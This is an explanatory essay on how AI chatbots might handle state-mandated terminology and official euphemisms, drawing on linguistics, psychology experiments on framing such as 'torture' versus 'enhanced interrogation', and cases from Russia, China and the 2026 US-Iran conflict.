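# How AI Systems Should Handle State-Mandated Terminology and Official Euphemisms

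## What official terminology and political euphemism are

Official terminology is the vocabulary that a government uses, and sometimes makes others use, for places, institutions, events and its own acts. Much of it is routine and useful, since tax codes and maps need fixed wording. Some of it is contested because it makes what happened sound milder than it was, or because it treats an open question as settled in the government's favour. Newspapers, map makers and translators have long had to decide how to handle such words. Developers of AI chatbots now have the same problem, since answering a question about a war, a border or a prison camp requires naming it.

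Officials and journalists can use different words for the same event, as they did after the United States began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. President Trump announced "major combat operations" to eliminate "imminent threats from the Iranian regime", according to Reason's *A War by Any Other Name* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that 13 American service members and thousands of Iranians had died by early June. Like other American news outlets, it called the conflict the Iran war, but the administration mostly did not. Reason's *Trump's 'Military Operation' Wordplay Can't Hide Iran War* (2026) quotes Trump's reason for preferring "military operation": "as a military operation, I don't need any approvals", whereas a war is supposed to go to Congress. In September Vice President JD Vance told reporters "I wouldn't call it a war". Iran fired at Kuwait the same day, in retaliation for American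 strikes earlier that week, according to *VANCE SAYS IRAN FIGHT ISN’T A ‘WAR’* by the Associated Press reporter Aamer Madhani.

### Euphemism, dysphemism and mandated terms

A euphemism is a milder word used in place of a more direct one, such as "passed away" for "died". A dysphemism is a harsher word used in place of a more neutral one. *General Semantics, Doublespeak, and Linguistic Survival in the Twentieth Century*, by the English professor William Lutz (1995), gives an example of each from American history textbooks. The textbooks long used the dysphemism "Custer Massacre" for a battle in which Indians defeated soldiers, and the euphemism "Battle of Sand Creek" for an attack in which soldiers killed mostly women, children and old people at a Cheyenne and Arapaho camp.

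Both definitions need a baseline against which a word can be judged milder or harsher. The most useful baseline is a plain description of who did what to whom, without the disputed label. An example is "The United States bombed Iran, and Iran fired missiles back." People who insist on the word "war" and people who reject it can both accept that description.

A mandated term is a word that a government requires, by law, licence, order or pressure. An official euphemism is a euphemism that a government uses for its own acts or policies, whether or not anyone else has to use it. A term can easily be one without being the other, but people often confuse them because the best-known recent example is both. Russia's government called its 2022 invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation" and forbade the country's media to call it a war.

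"Military operation", Trump's term for the war with Iran, is an official euphemism that nobody outside the government has to repeat. The same goes for "enhanced interrogation techniques", the CIA's phrase for torture. Although the Trump administration avoids the word "war" for Iran, it has been trying to rename the Department of Defense the "Department of War". Executive Order 14347, *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), lets the Secretary of Defense use "Secretary of War" as a secondary title and directs all executive agencies to "recognize and accommodate" such titles. The mandate is weak because it binds only agencies, and "Department of Defense" remains the statutory name until Congress changes the law. In July 2026 the House passed a bill that would do so, by 216 votes to 212, and a Senate committee advanced a similar provision, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell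 Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law*. In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still drafting its spending bill for the "Department of Defense".

The new name, Department of War, is not a euphemism. Decades earlier, in *Language, Appearance, and Reality*, Lutz had complained that the change from War Department to Defense Department was "more pleasing if misleading". (He dates the change to 1947, but that year Congress turned the War Department into the Department of the Army. The new body above the services took the name Department of Defense in 1949.) On his view, the 2025 order undoes a euphemism. A defender of the 1949 name could answer that "War" is a dysphemism, since armed forces also deter attacks and guard borders. Mandated terms can also be clearly harsh. Russian law, for example, makes media outlets attach the label "foreign agent" to people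 and organisations on a state list. We therefore can't tell much about whether a word misleads from a government requiring it, and a rule for chatbots that treats all mandated terms alike will get some of them wrong.

### Orwell's essay and Lutz's four kinds

Most modern writing on the subject starts from George Orwell's 1946 essay *Politics and the English Language*. Its best-known line is that "political speech and writing are largely the defence of the indefensible". Orwell grants that people can defend things like the Soviet purges or the atomic bombing of Japan, but only with arguments that are too brutal for most listeners and that contradict what their parties claim to stand for. A vague phrase lets a speaker refer to the act without starting the argument. Officials speak of "pacification" when aircraft bomb villages and soldiers drive out the inhabitants, and of "transfer of population"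 when peasants lose their farms and walk away with what they can carry. Orwell thought such phrases let people name things "without calling up mental pictures of them".

Orwell also argued that bad usage spreads by imitation, even among people who know better, because ready-made phrases save effort. This claim matters at least as much for language models as his first. He described the worst modern prose as "gumming together long strips of words" that somebody else had already arranged. A writer who works like this can repeat a government's euphemism without sharing the government's aims, or even noticing. The essay offers examples but no measurements, and Orwell says he is guessing when he claims that German, Russian and Italian decayed under dictatorship. Psychologists have since run experiments to test whether a milder word changes what readers think of an act.

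Lutz turned this kind of criticism into a classification. Doublespeak, as Lutz (1989), in *The World of Doublespeak*, defines it, is language that "pretends to communicate but really doesn't", and it comes in at least four kinds:

- Euphemism, when a speaker uses it to mislead. In 1984 the US State Department announced that its human rights reports would replace "killing" with "unlawful or arbitrary deprivation of life".
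- Jargon, when specialists use it on outsiders who will not understand it. After one of its Boeing 727s crashed in 1978 and three passengers died, National Airlines made a profit on the insurance. It accounted for the money in a footnote about "the involuntary conversion of a 727".
- Gobbledygook, a pile of long words. Alan Greenspan, then a presidential economic adviser, told a Senate committee in 1974 about the timing needed to "stem the acceleration in risk premiums created by falling incomes".
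- Inflated language, which makes ordinary or unwelcome things sound impressive. Chrysler "initiates a career alternative enhancement program" when it lays off five thousand workers.

The classification depends more on how words are used than on the words themselves. "Passed away" is not doublespeak when someone says it to a grieving family, because it misleads nobody. "Involuntary conversion" is a legal term for the loss of property, and Lutz does not object to lawyers using it among themselves. He distinguishes the cases by asking who is saying what to whom, under what conditions, with what intent and with what results.

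Intent is the weakest part of that test. The State Department said it chose its phrase because it was more accurate. Lutz dismisses this and says the real purpose was to avoid discussing killings by governments that Washington supported. He may well be right about the motive, but the department's reason had some merit. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary deprivation of life in nearly the same words, and the phrase excludes lawful killings, such as many of those in combat. A phrase can be both a technical term and a convenient way to obscure the facts. A chatbot usually has no good evidence about which purpose an official had in mind, so a workable rule for it has to rely on the other parts of the test, especially who will read the word and what they will understand by it.

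### Names, classifications and redescriptions

Official words also differ in what it would take for them to be wrong, and most of the later argument turns on this.

Names are the simplest kind. "Gulf of America" and "Gulf of Mexico" refer to the same body of water, and "Department of War" and "Department of Defense" refer to the same ministry. Inspecting the water would not show which name is true. Lutz gives the example of "Red China", which became the "People's Republic of China" in American usage in 1972, when President Nixon adopted the name that the Chinese government had used since 1949. Lutz notes that nothing in China changed as a result. Names still have political meaning, since using a state's own name for itself can signal recognition and renaming a gulf can suggest ownership. But readers mainly need to know what a name refers to.

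Classifications are different because they have criteria. "War", "genocide" and "terrorism" each place an event in a category, and the placement can be correct, incorrect or unsettled. The 1948 Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, so two people can agree on every death and still disagree about whether the deaths amount to genocide. Classifications often have legal consequences. Under the War Powers Resolution, a US law of 1973, the president must notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into action without its authorisation, and the law generally limits such action to 60 days (Axios, 2026). On May 1, as that period ran out for the Iran campaign, Trump wrote to Congress that hostilities had "terminated". PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) reported that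 the same letter made clear that the war might be far from over. The 1949 Geneva Conventions address this sort of move by applying to any armed conflict between states that have signed them, even if one side does not recognise a state of war.

Lutz thinks classification is entirely a matter of convention. He argues that no killing is murder until a society agrees on what to call murder and a court applies the label, and that "terrorist" will have an objective meaning only once people agree on its definition. He seems right that the criteria come from convention. But that doesn't make every label equally good once the criteria exist, and they plainly exist for "war" in its everyday sense of sustained fighting between states.

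An official number can also depend on a classification, and anyone who repeats the number repeats the classification too. Madhani reported that in July 2026 the Pentagon moved four dead soldiers and dozens of wounded from its casualty totals for the Iran war to a new category, "Overseas Operations". They had died or been wounded after a brief ceasefire collapsed.

The remaining kind is the redescription, in which a government describes its own act in words that leave out the feature people object to. Examples include Orwell's "pacification" and "vocational education and training centres", China's phrase for the places where it detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang from 2017. One can judge a redescription by comparing it with what happened, for instance by asking whether the trainees could go home, without consulting a treaty or statute. Redescriptions are harder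 to handle than lies because they are often partly true. The Xinjiang centres, for example, had classes as well as guards.

A phrase can belong to more than one kind, depending on the audience. "Military operation" redescribes the bombing of Iran for the general public and classifies it for Congress as something that needs no vote.

### How a chatbot comes to use one word and not another

A chatbot is a language model with other software around it. The model produces text in pieces, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given all the text so far, and the software picks from the likely ones. The process does not use a table of approved terms. The probabilities that favour "war" over "military operation" come from several sources.

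The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of web pages, books and other documents. English-language news would probably continue the sentence "In February 2022 Russia launched" with "its invasion of Ukraine", while Russian state media would probably use the Russian for "a special military operation". A model trained on both will favor one or the other depending on how much of each its training data contained and which the current text resembles more. At this stage, the model roughly resembles Orwell's writer who gums together other people's phrases.

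Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. Developers show the model examples of good answers. People, or other models following written guidelines, then score its attempts, and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Developers can use this step to teach a model to describe disputes from several sides or, under a censorship regime, to use official wording or stay silent.

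The finished model then goes to an operator, the company or agency that deploys it in a product and gives it standing instructions. These instructions come before every conversation, and users usually don't see them. A newspaper could include its style guide, and a US military office could tell the model to use "Department of War" throughout.

Many services also run filters, separate programs that check the user's message before the model receives it or the answer before the user sees it. Some match lists of forbidden words, and others are small models themselves. A filter can block an answer, cut it off partway or replace it with a stock reply. Filters are part of the service rather than the model, so when someone downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, their copy lacks the company's filters but retains everything the model learned in training.

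The user's prompt comes last, along with any web pages the chatbot retrieves to answer it. The model's reply continues from this text, so it tends to reuse the same vocabulary. If someone asks in Russian about losses in the "special military operation," the reply is more likely to use that phrase.

Outsiders can't easily tell these causes apart. If a chatbot writes "military operation" about Iran, the phrase may come from wire stories that quoted the president, from an operator's rule or from the user's own question, and each has a different remedy.

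### Four responses to an official term

A model can respond to an official term in one of four ways when it asserts something in its own voice, as opposed to quoting, translating or drafting for someone. A faithful translation of a Russian defence ministry statement, for example, will keep the ministry's phrase "special military operation".

| Response | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
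| Adopt | Uses the official term in its own voice, without comment | "The military operation in Iran began on February 28, 2026." |
| Attribute | Reports the term as the word that a named government uses | "On February 28, 2026 the United States began what the Trump administration calls a military operation in Iran." |
| Flag | Uses the term and tells the reader that it is disputed, required or misleading | "The military operation in Iran (many news outlets call it a war) began on February 28, 2026." |
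| Decline the term | Does the task but uses another word | "The United States began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026." |

Attributing a word means telling the reader whose word it is and leaving the reader to judge it. This is easy to confuse with flagging, in which the model adds a claim about the word itself that could be wrong.

Declining a term also differs from a refusal, in which the model gives no substantive answer. A model that declines a term still gives the user the summary or the date, but in different words. Those words can be a plain description, as in the table, or a rival label. For example, "the United States went to war with Iran" declines the administration's term but takes the other side on the classification.

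A model has the same four options for figures. If it gives the Pentagon's current total as the number of Americans killed in the war, it has adopted the July reclassification, even though its answer contains no euphemism. It could instead attribute the total to the Pentagon, add that the total leaves out four soldiers who died after the ceasefire failed, or give a total that includes them.

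## How a milder word changes judgement without a false statement

Someone can read a true sentence and come away with a wrong idea of what happened. "The CIA used enhanced interrogation techniques on Abu Zubaydah" and "The CIA tortured Abu Zubaydah" refer to the same events of 2002, when interrogators waterboarded him, a suspected al-Qaeda member, at least 83 times in one month. The milder sentence is not false, since the CIA did interrogate him and went beyond ordinary methods. But a reader who knows nothing else about the case could easily picture only long hours, bright lights and shouting.

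The phrase "enhanced interrogation techniques" softens judgement partly because it doesn't describe the techniques, so readers rely on the words' usual associations. "Interrogation" suggests a police station, and "enhanced" normally describes something improved. The phrase also implies a justification. An interrogation is an attempt to get information, so anyone who accepts the word has partly accepted that the prisoner knew something and that the CIA hurt him to learn it.

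Stratagem's *To name the war* argues that the phrase "special military operation" makes the invasion of Ukraine sound like a limited, professional action and casts the enemy as something less than a state. A reader can pick up both impressions even when the sentence containing the phrase only gives a date.

A milder wording can change judgement without being vague. Global Voices' *The main effort of Russian propaganda language is to give the impression* (2023) argues that Russian state media mostly replace connotations and leave meanings unchanged, and compares this with a study of how doctors name a diagnosis. Patients who read "heart failure" said they would diet and take their medicine. Those who read that they had fluid in their lungs because their heart wasn't pumping well took their health much less seriously. The milder wording lacks only the word "failure" and gives more detail, since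 it states where the fluid is and why.

Psychologists call these framing effects and distinguish two kinds. In an equivalency frame only the wording changes, as with "5% fat" and "95% fat free". In an emphasis frame the wording brings some facts forward and drops others. Farrow, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2021) point out in *'Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool'* that most euphemisms fall somewhere between, because their meanings only partly overlap with those of the plain terms. A "facilitating payment" may be a bribe, but the term could also describe a fee for a legitimate service. Supplying the facts should help undo a euphemism's effect if readers judge an act leniently because the word hid those facts, but it may not help if they are responding to the sound of the word.

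There are reasons to expect a word's sound to matter. Farrow and colleagues draw on a proposal by the psychologists Tamar Kreps and Benoît Monin that people have rough templates of wrongdoing and start judging morally when something matches one. Calling a bribe a "facilitating payment" avoids the match. They also cite an experiment in which people judged the same stories less harshly when reading them in a foreign language, perhaps because the words stirred weaker feelings.

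### Bandura on the people who use the word

The psychologist Albert Bandura focused on the people who do the harm rather than the reader. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) starts from the idea that people refrain from cruelty largely because they expect to condemn themselves for it. They can suspend this self-condemnation for a particular act while keeping their moral standards intact, which Bandura calls moral disengagement. A guard can sincerely believe that torture is wrong and still take part in it if he doesn't think of his own work as torture.

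People can disengage morally from harmful conduct by redescribing it, obscuring their own part in it, ignoring its consequences, or blaming and dehumanising the victims. Euphemistic labelling is a form of redescription. Bandura groups it with moral justification (the act serves a worthy cause) and advantageous comparison (the other side does worse), and he considers the three together, rather than euphemism alone, the most powerful means of disengagement.

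Bandura's examples go beyond soft vocabulary. Bomber crews talk of "servicing the target", as if they worked for a public utility. Members of the Nixon administration used a sports term, "game plan", for a criminal conspiracy. Bandura also includes the agentless passive, as in "the village was bombed", which makes an act look like the work of nameless forces. That sentence contains no euphemism, so a list of words for a chatbot to avoid would not catch it. The plain description from the previous section would catch it, because it has to include who did the bombing.

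The speaker's side of the theory has less experimental support than its fame suggests. Bandura writes that people behave much more cruelly when assault has a sanitised label than when it is called aggression, and cites a single experiment, which Edward Diener and colleagues published in 1975. Farrow and colleagues describe a more recent study by Rittenburg, Gladney and Stephenson (2016), in which participants read business scenarios. When the wording was euphemistic, they rated an action as more appropriate and were more likely to say they would take it themselves. This is close to what Bandura predicts, although the study measured stated intentions rather than behaviour.

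*Situationally Selective Activation of Moral Disengagement Mechanisms in School Bullying* compared how strongly people morally disengaged in different situations, and its results are less encouraging. Moral justification was much higher when the victim was mean than in the other situations, with standardised differences of about 0.7. For euphemistic labelling, the differences were only about 0.1 to 0.2. People seem to justify bullying more when the situation offers an excuse, but their use of mild words hardly changes. The study doesn't show whether mild words make bullying more likely, which is the part of the theory that matters most here.

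The effect may be easier to see in organisations than in individuals. Kristen Lucas and Jeremy Fyke studied the sexual abuse scandal at Penn State University and found that euphemisms impaired ethical decisions, according to a summary by Farrow and colleagues. When someone reports wrongdoing to a superior in mild words, the superior can more easily misread the report and do nothing, even if nobody involved lies.

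A milder word can also mislead without anyone intending it to. *Moral disengagement in psychiatric inpatient care for individuals who engage in self-injury* discusses hospital terms such as "observation", which have legitimate clinical meanings. Patients have described the constant supervision as deeply coercive. According to the paper, a technical term functions as a euphemism when it replaces a concrete account of what staff do to the patient, but this doesn't show that the staff meant to hide anything. Whether a term has replaced such an account is a more useful question for a chatbot than Lutz's question about intent, because the chatbot can often answer it by reading the text.

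### Experiments on "torture" and other harsh words

The evidence about hearers is better. Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling the narrative*, ran four studies with 1,906 US residents in total. Participants read short statements about what someone had done, with either an agreeable or a disagreeable term for it. Emily, for example, worked at "a meat processing plant" or at "a slaughterhouse". Kara-Yakoubian (2021), in *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, explains what each study measured:

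- In Studies 1 and 2 participants rated how far they agreed with the action, how true and how deceptive the statement was, and whether it was strictly speaking a lie.
- In Study 3 they judged the speaker's trustworthiness and moral character, and how much criticism the speaker deserved.
- In Study 4 some participants also received factual details about the event, and everyone rated only their agreement with the action.

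Replacing a disagreeable term such as "torture" with an agreeable one such as "enhanced interrogation" made people judge the action more favourably. They still considered both descriptions largely truthful, and they rated speakers who used either one as more trustworthy and moral than liars. In Study 4, details about the action reduced the effect of the wording but did not eliminate it.

Study 4's result is roughly what we would expect if readers were filling gaps, since a detailed account leaves fewer gaps to fill. The remaining effect could come from connotation or from details that were still too sparse, and Walker and colleagues can't say which. Kara-Yakoubian notes that it is unclear which property of euphemisms makes them work, and that they may just arouse less negative emotion.

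Surveys also suggest that concrete detail strongly affects support for torture. Political Violence at Glance's *Stop Trying to Convince Americans that Torture Doesn’t Work* (2022) describes an experiment in which 76% of participants supported torture in an imaginary scenario. Telling people that it probably wouldn't produce new information lowered support only to 74%, while telling them instead that the interrogation "might last a month" lowered it to 60%. The American Conservative's *Torture and Public Opinion* quotes the political scientists Paul Gronke, Darius Rejali and Peter Miller, who found that 81% of Americans opposed electric shock and at least 84% opposed sexual humiliation when pollsters named the techniques. *Are Americans really okay with torture?*, a survey experiment that followed the US Senate's 2014 report on CIA detention, found anything from slim support to substantial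 opposition, depending on what the question brought to mind, such as the September 11 attacks or the specific tactics.

A detailed description does not fully remove the effect of a milder word, however. Kimberly Rios and Dominik Mischkowski, psychologists at Ohio University, gave participants identical descriptions of the CIA's practices, titled either "Torture of Terrorism Suspects" or "Enhanced Interrogation of Terrorism Suspects", and then asked questions that used the same label. According to Ohio University (2019), they ran five experiments with 293 to 1,223 people each, including a nationally representative sample of 1,050. In all five, people who saw "torture" judged the practices more negatively. They also perceived the practices as more severe, felt more empathy for the prisoner and were more willing to sign a petition against the practices. The effect appeared among both liberals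 and conservatives and was slightly stronger among conservatives, according to the study's abstract on Ohio Forum.

The questions also used the label, so a participant who opposes "torture" may be stating a principle about the word rather than rejudging the acts. The changes in perceived severity and empathy make this less likely to be the full explanation.

The fifth experiment added two other labels, "interrogation" and "harsh interrogation", and both had about the same effect as "enhanced interrogation". So the word "enhanced" may have contributed almost nothing, and most of the effect may have come from avoiding the word "torture". If that is right, a chatbot that replaces "enhanced interrogation" with "interrogation", or with the "harsh interrogation" that some American newspapers preferred, changes little for its reader. To change more, it would have to say "torture", or describe the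 waterboarding and accept that some of the difference in judgement will remain.

Walker and colleagues compared agreeable terms with disagreeable ones, so their result doesn't show whether the mild word softens people's judgement or the harsh word hardens it. A harsher reaction also doesn't mean that the harsh word is biased. "Torture" has legal criteria, and it is the accurate word for an act that meets them, even though it makes readers angrier.

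Their participants also didn't know who was speaking or whether the speaker had an interest in the matter, which people usually do know in real politics. Walker (2023) reports eight experiments with 4,828 participants in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*. Some of the experiments used partisan phrases such as "expand voting rights" and "reduce election security". Partisans trusted speakers who used their own side's phrase more than speakers who said "relax voter ID requirements and expand mail-in voting". They viewed speakers who used the other side's phrase as untrustworthy, immoral and closed-minded. Partisan wording also pushed Democrats and Republicans further apart in their judgements of the events themselves.

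None of these experiments used a chatbot as the speaker, so it's hard to say which result would apply to one. If users see a chatbot as neutral, they might be less on guard and react to its wording more as they would to an anonymous statement than to a press secretary's. Users who suspect it of political bias might react more like the partisans in Walker's dissertation.

### Six corporate euphemisms

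Farrow and colleagues took the question to France and to business. They recruited 680 people through an online work platform and divided them into four groups of 170. Each person read six short scenarios about companies, either all ethical or all unethical, and either all in plain terms or all in euphemisms. Participants rated each company's conduct from 1 (very unethical) to 7 (very ethical) and said whether they would sign a petition about it. These are the average ratings for the unethical scenarios, with the share of people willing to sign a petition against the practice:

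| Plain term | Euphemism | Rating, plain | Rating, euphemism | Would sign, plain | Would sign, euphemism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polluted a river | Discharged effluents in a river | 1.18 | 1.08 | 84% | 84% |
| Spread sewage sludge on farmland | Spread biosolids on farmland | 2.35 | 3.18 | 48% | 35% |
| Fired several employees | Invited collaborators to continue their careers in more promising sectors | 3.52 | 4.71 | 11% | 6% |
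| Paid a bribe | Paid a soft commission | 1.56 | 2.00 | 53% | 50% |
| Used a supplier that employs young children | Used a supplier that hires young employees under the legal working age | 1.18 | 1.76 | 80% | 65% |
| Used harassment to make employees resign | Increased "professional constraints", leading to "voluntary termination" | 1.11 | 3.00 | 81% | 28% |

Readers judged five of the six practices more favourably when a euphemism described them. The exception was the polluted river, where they judged "discharged effluents" slightly more harshly than "polluted". This difference is statistically significant in the simple comparison, but it is only a tenth of a point near the bottom of the scale, and it is weaker once the analysis controls for readers' characteristics. It mostly shows that a technical word doesn't guarantee a milder judgement.

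Support for the petition changed less consistently, and in the simple comparison it dropped significantly only in the sludge, child labour and harassment scenarios. Calling a bribe a "soft commission" made it look a little better but did not make people noticeably less willing to protest.

The harassment result is the most striking and probably the least informative about words as such. The plain version told readers that the company wanted to push people out without paying them compensation. The other version omitted both the motive and the money, and called the departures voluntary. Readers who had less to object to objected less. The child labour pair is more interesting, because the euphemism actually mentions that the workers are below the legal age and the practice still looked milder. (Some readers may have pictured fifteen-year-olds.)

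Farrow and colleagues expected euphemisms to fail with people who regard companies as hypocritical, but they found no such protection in the unethical scenarios. If the same holds for governments, a reader's general cynicism about officials won't do much to counter a particular phrase. One French sample and six business scenarios are not enough evidence to assume that the finding extends to governments.

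### Lying and misleading

Walker and colleagues' participants distinguished lying from misleading, as philosophers also do. Jennifer Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) gives a well-known philosophical account of the distinction. Roughly, people lie when they say something they believe to be false in a setting where they are vouching for its truth, not joking or speaking in metaphors. They mislead when they give someone a false belief in another way, usually with true words from which the hearer draws the wrong conclusion.

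One way to test whether a euphemism is false or only misleading is to add the missing fact and check for a contradiction. "The CIA used enhanced interrogation techniques on Abu Zubaydah, and they were torture" is consistent. The euphemism therefore doesn't deny that torture took place, and an official who uses it to suggest mild treatment misleads people without lying to them. President George W. Bush went further in September 2006 when he said "The United States does not torture", which does contradict the added fact. Whether he lied depends on what he believed, and government lawyers had given him a very narrow definition of torture to rely on.

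Saul argues that misleading is generally no better than lying, all else being equal. She imagines a cook who wants to kill a guest who is allergic to peanuts. The guest asks whether the meal contains peanuts, and the cook, who has used peanut oil, replies truthfully that he didn't put any peanuts in. It would be odd to think better of him for avoiding a lie.

Her critics Felix Timmermann and Emanuel Viebahn argue that the choice between lying and misleading can still matter morally, because liars commit themselves to a claim they believe false and people who merely mislead do not. An older defence of the distinction holds hearers partly responsible for the conclusions they draw. That defence is weak for "enhanced interrogation", because the CIA's programme was secret and hearers can't be blamed for failing to infer details that the government had classified.

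Going by Walker and colleagues, the public seems closer to the critics than to Saul. Walker says in the University of Waterloo's *The truth about doublespeak* that avoiding false claims can give a speaker "plausible deniability of dishonesty". This explains why officials would choose a euphemism over a lie, but it doesn't justify the choice. The participants who judged speakers so leniently were also judging descriptions of a well-known action, and might have been less forgiving if the words had fooled them.

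Lying and misleading both usually require intent, so this debate is hard to apply to a chatbot. A model could repeat "enhanced interrogation" without meaning to deceive and still leave the reader with the same false picture. What honesty requires of the model therefore needs a separate argument.

### The euphemism treadmill

Euphemisms can also wear out. In the 1990s the psychologist Steven Pinker described a "euphemism treadmill", in which people invent a polite word for something they find unpleasant, the word picks up the unpleasant associations, and they have to invent another. "Toilet" was once a euphemism, and many Americans now find it blunt and say "bathroom" or "restroom". Pinker's explanation is that a new word does not change how people think of the thing, so their attitude eventually colours the new word too.

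"Special needs" may now leave a worse impression than the word it was meant to soften. In *“Special needs” is an ineffective euphemism*, Gernsbacher, Raimond and colleagues (2016) asked 530 American adults to rank four imaginary people as, for instance, a possible roommate or workmate. Participants put a person with no label last 26.6% of the time, a person who "has a disability" 33.4% of the time and a person who "has special needs" 40.4% of the time. They also produced more negative associations to "special needs" than to "disability". Participants with a personal connection to disability did not view "special needs" any more favourably than "disability".

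Gernsbacher and colleagues conclude that the phrase has become a dysphemism. But their experiment measured reactions at only one point in time, so it can't show that people once heard the phrase more favourably. They also blame its vagueness and its association with special schools, which might have made it a bad choice from the start. Whatever the cause, vague wording sometimes leads readers to imagine something worse instead of something nicer.

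The euphemism treadmill implies that an official term should benefit the government less as people learn what it refers to. Evidence from Russia gives this some support. The authorities prohibited the word "war" from March 4, 2022, but commenters on the Russian social network VKontakte used it much more than the official "special military operation" that spring, according to Global Voices' *War is war VKontakte users discuss the Russian invasion of Ukraine* (2022). Nearly three years into the invasion, The Free Press' *What Do Russians Think of the War?* reported that hardly anyone in Moscow called it anything but a war, while television news and recruiting posters kept to the official term. Stratagem adds that the term soon came to identify supporters of the war. Many Russians may now learn more from it about the speaker than about the fighting.

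This is evidence about which words people use, not about how they judge the war. Some of the VKontakte comments that said "war" supported it. The euphemism treadmill can also be slow. Rios and Mischkowski ran their first three experiments in the weeks after the Senate published its report on the CIA's programme, when Americans had more reason than ever to know what "enhanced interrogation" meant. The phrase still drew a milder response than "torture". Two years later, it drew no milder a response than plain "interrogation". That might mean the phrase had lost some of its effect, but nobody ran the same comparison when it was new.

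The experiments measured people's reactions only once, so they can't show whether an official term keeps its effect when a government repeats it for years. Repetition might make people see through a euphemism, or it might make the euphemism the ordinary name for the thing, so that people stop noticing it. Apart from "enhanced interrogation", the experiments provide little evidence about phrases that states issue, and almost none about phrases that states punish people for avoiding.

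A euphemism also loses its effect faster with some audiences than with others. Muscovites with relatives at the front can compare the phrase "special military operation" with what those relatives tell them. Few people outside Xinjiang have met anyone who was in a "vocational education and training centre", so that phrase may still soften their judgement as much as it did when officials coined it. A chatbot has to answer both groups, often without knowing which one a reader belongs to.

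## How governments impose words and how editors and map makers respond

Governments have several ways to get other people to use their words, from prison sentences to repetition. The table lists the most forceful first.

| Means | Who issues the word | Who has to use it | What disobedience costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Legislators, prosecutors and courts | Everyone in the country | A fine or prison |
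| Press directive | A ruling party or ministry | Editors and journalists | A reprimand, dismissal or closure |
| Licence | A regulator | Companies that need its permission | The permission, and with it the market |
| Name register | A naming board | Government agencies | Nothing for outsiders |
| Loss of access | A leader's office | Reporters who want to attend its events | A place at the events |
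| Example | Any official who speaks in public | Nobody | Nothing |

How forcefully a government imposes a term is a poor predictor of whether writers will adopt it. Many Russians kept writing "war" under threat of prison, while American newspapers almost stopped calling waterboarding "torture" even though nobody could have punished them for using the word.

### Russia's law on false information

On February 26, 2022, two days after Russia invaded Ukraine, its media regulator, Roskomnadzor, ordered ten news outlets to delete reports that described an attack, an invasion or a declaration of war. It told them to rely on official Russian sources. On March 4, Russia made it a crime to knowingly spread false information about the armed forces. The basic offense first carried up to three years in prison, and parliament later raised the maximum to five. The maximum is ten years if, for instance,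 the speaker abuses an official position or acts out of hatred, and fifteen if the information has grave consequences. Under a companion rule, people who "discredit" the armed forces are fined the first time and can go to prison if they do it again within a year.

The law doesn't mention the word "war". People widely believed that it covered "war" and "invasion" because the Kremlin had already taken a hard line against such words, according to The Intercept's *Google Ordered Russian Translators Not to Call War in Ukraine a War*. Editors therefore have no list of safe words. Only silence and the official phrase "special military operation" are clearly safe, so a vague law may protect that phrase better than a precise one would.

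In July 2022 a Moscow court sentenced Alexei Gorinov, a district councillor, to seven years under the new law. At a council meeting he had objected to holding a children's drawing contest while children were dying in Ukraine, and called for an end to the war.

President Putin used the word himself that December, when he told reporters that Russia's goal was "to end this war". Nikita Yuferev, a councillor in St Petersburg, asked prosecutors to investigate him for spreading false information, without success. In March 2024, Putin's spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that the invasion had begun as a special military operation but had become a war for Russia once the West joined in on Ukraine's side. He later added that its legal status had not changed.

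Peskov's explanation suggests that the law protects the government's account of who is to blame for the war more than it protects a choice of word. In February 2023 Putin had said that the West started the war and that Russia was using force to stop it. An official can use "war" in that sense without accusing Russia of anything, but Gorinov used it to accuse Russia. Saying "war" marked a speaker as a critic of the Kremlin in 2022, so a reader relying on that would have misread Peskov two years later.

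### China's fixed formulations

Chinese officials use the word *tifa*, roughly "formulation", for the exact phrase that the Communist Party wants people to use for a policy, an event or an institution. The Sinologist Michael Schoenhals described the system in *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992). Party leaders choose the important phrases. The party's propaganda department tells editors which phrases to use or avoid, and the *People's Daily* and the state news agency Xinhua provide models for others to copy.

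Schoenhals argues that the party gains power over what people say by controlling the form in which they say it. Critics find it hard to express their criticism in the approved phrases, and if they use other phrases, they give officials a reason to ignore or punish them. When officials praise a good *tifa* as "scientific", Schoenhals takes them to mean that it is politically useful, whether or not it is true.

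On April 26, 1989, an editorial in the *People's Daily* described the student protests in Beijing as "turmoil" (*dongluan*), a word that the party also applied to the Cultural Revolution. The word implied a plot against the party, which exposed the students to punishment. They demanded that the leadership withdraw it, and the leadership refused. In June, after soldiers had killed hundreds and perhaps thousands of people, officials spoke of a "counter-revolutionary rebellion". Later they preferred "political disturbance", and the party's 2021 resolution on its own history uses "serious political disturbance". The official term changed from a dysphemism for the protests to a euphemism for the whole episode, including the killings, but the party still held that it was right to send in the army.

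Fixed wording is useful to outsiders because changes are easier to notice. Researchers at the China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press, count how often particular formulations appear in party newspapers and treat a new or missing one as a sign of a policy shift.

Xinhua's list of banned and discouraged words, which it revised in July 2016, shows how ordinary much of this work looks from inside a newsroom. The list rules out crude words for disabled people, as most style guides do, but also "Republic of China" for Taiwan's present government, which reporters must call the "Taiwan authorities". If they can't avoid the name of an official Taiwanese body, they must put it in quotation marks. Western newspapers use quotation marks the same way around "special military operation", and in both cases the marks mean that readers shouldn't take the words at face value. A censor can require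 quotation marks as easily as a euphemism, so their presence doesn't show that an editor was free to choose them.

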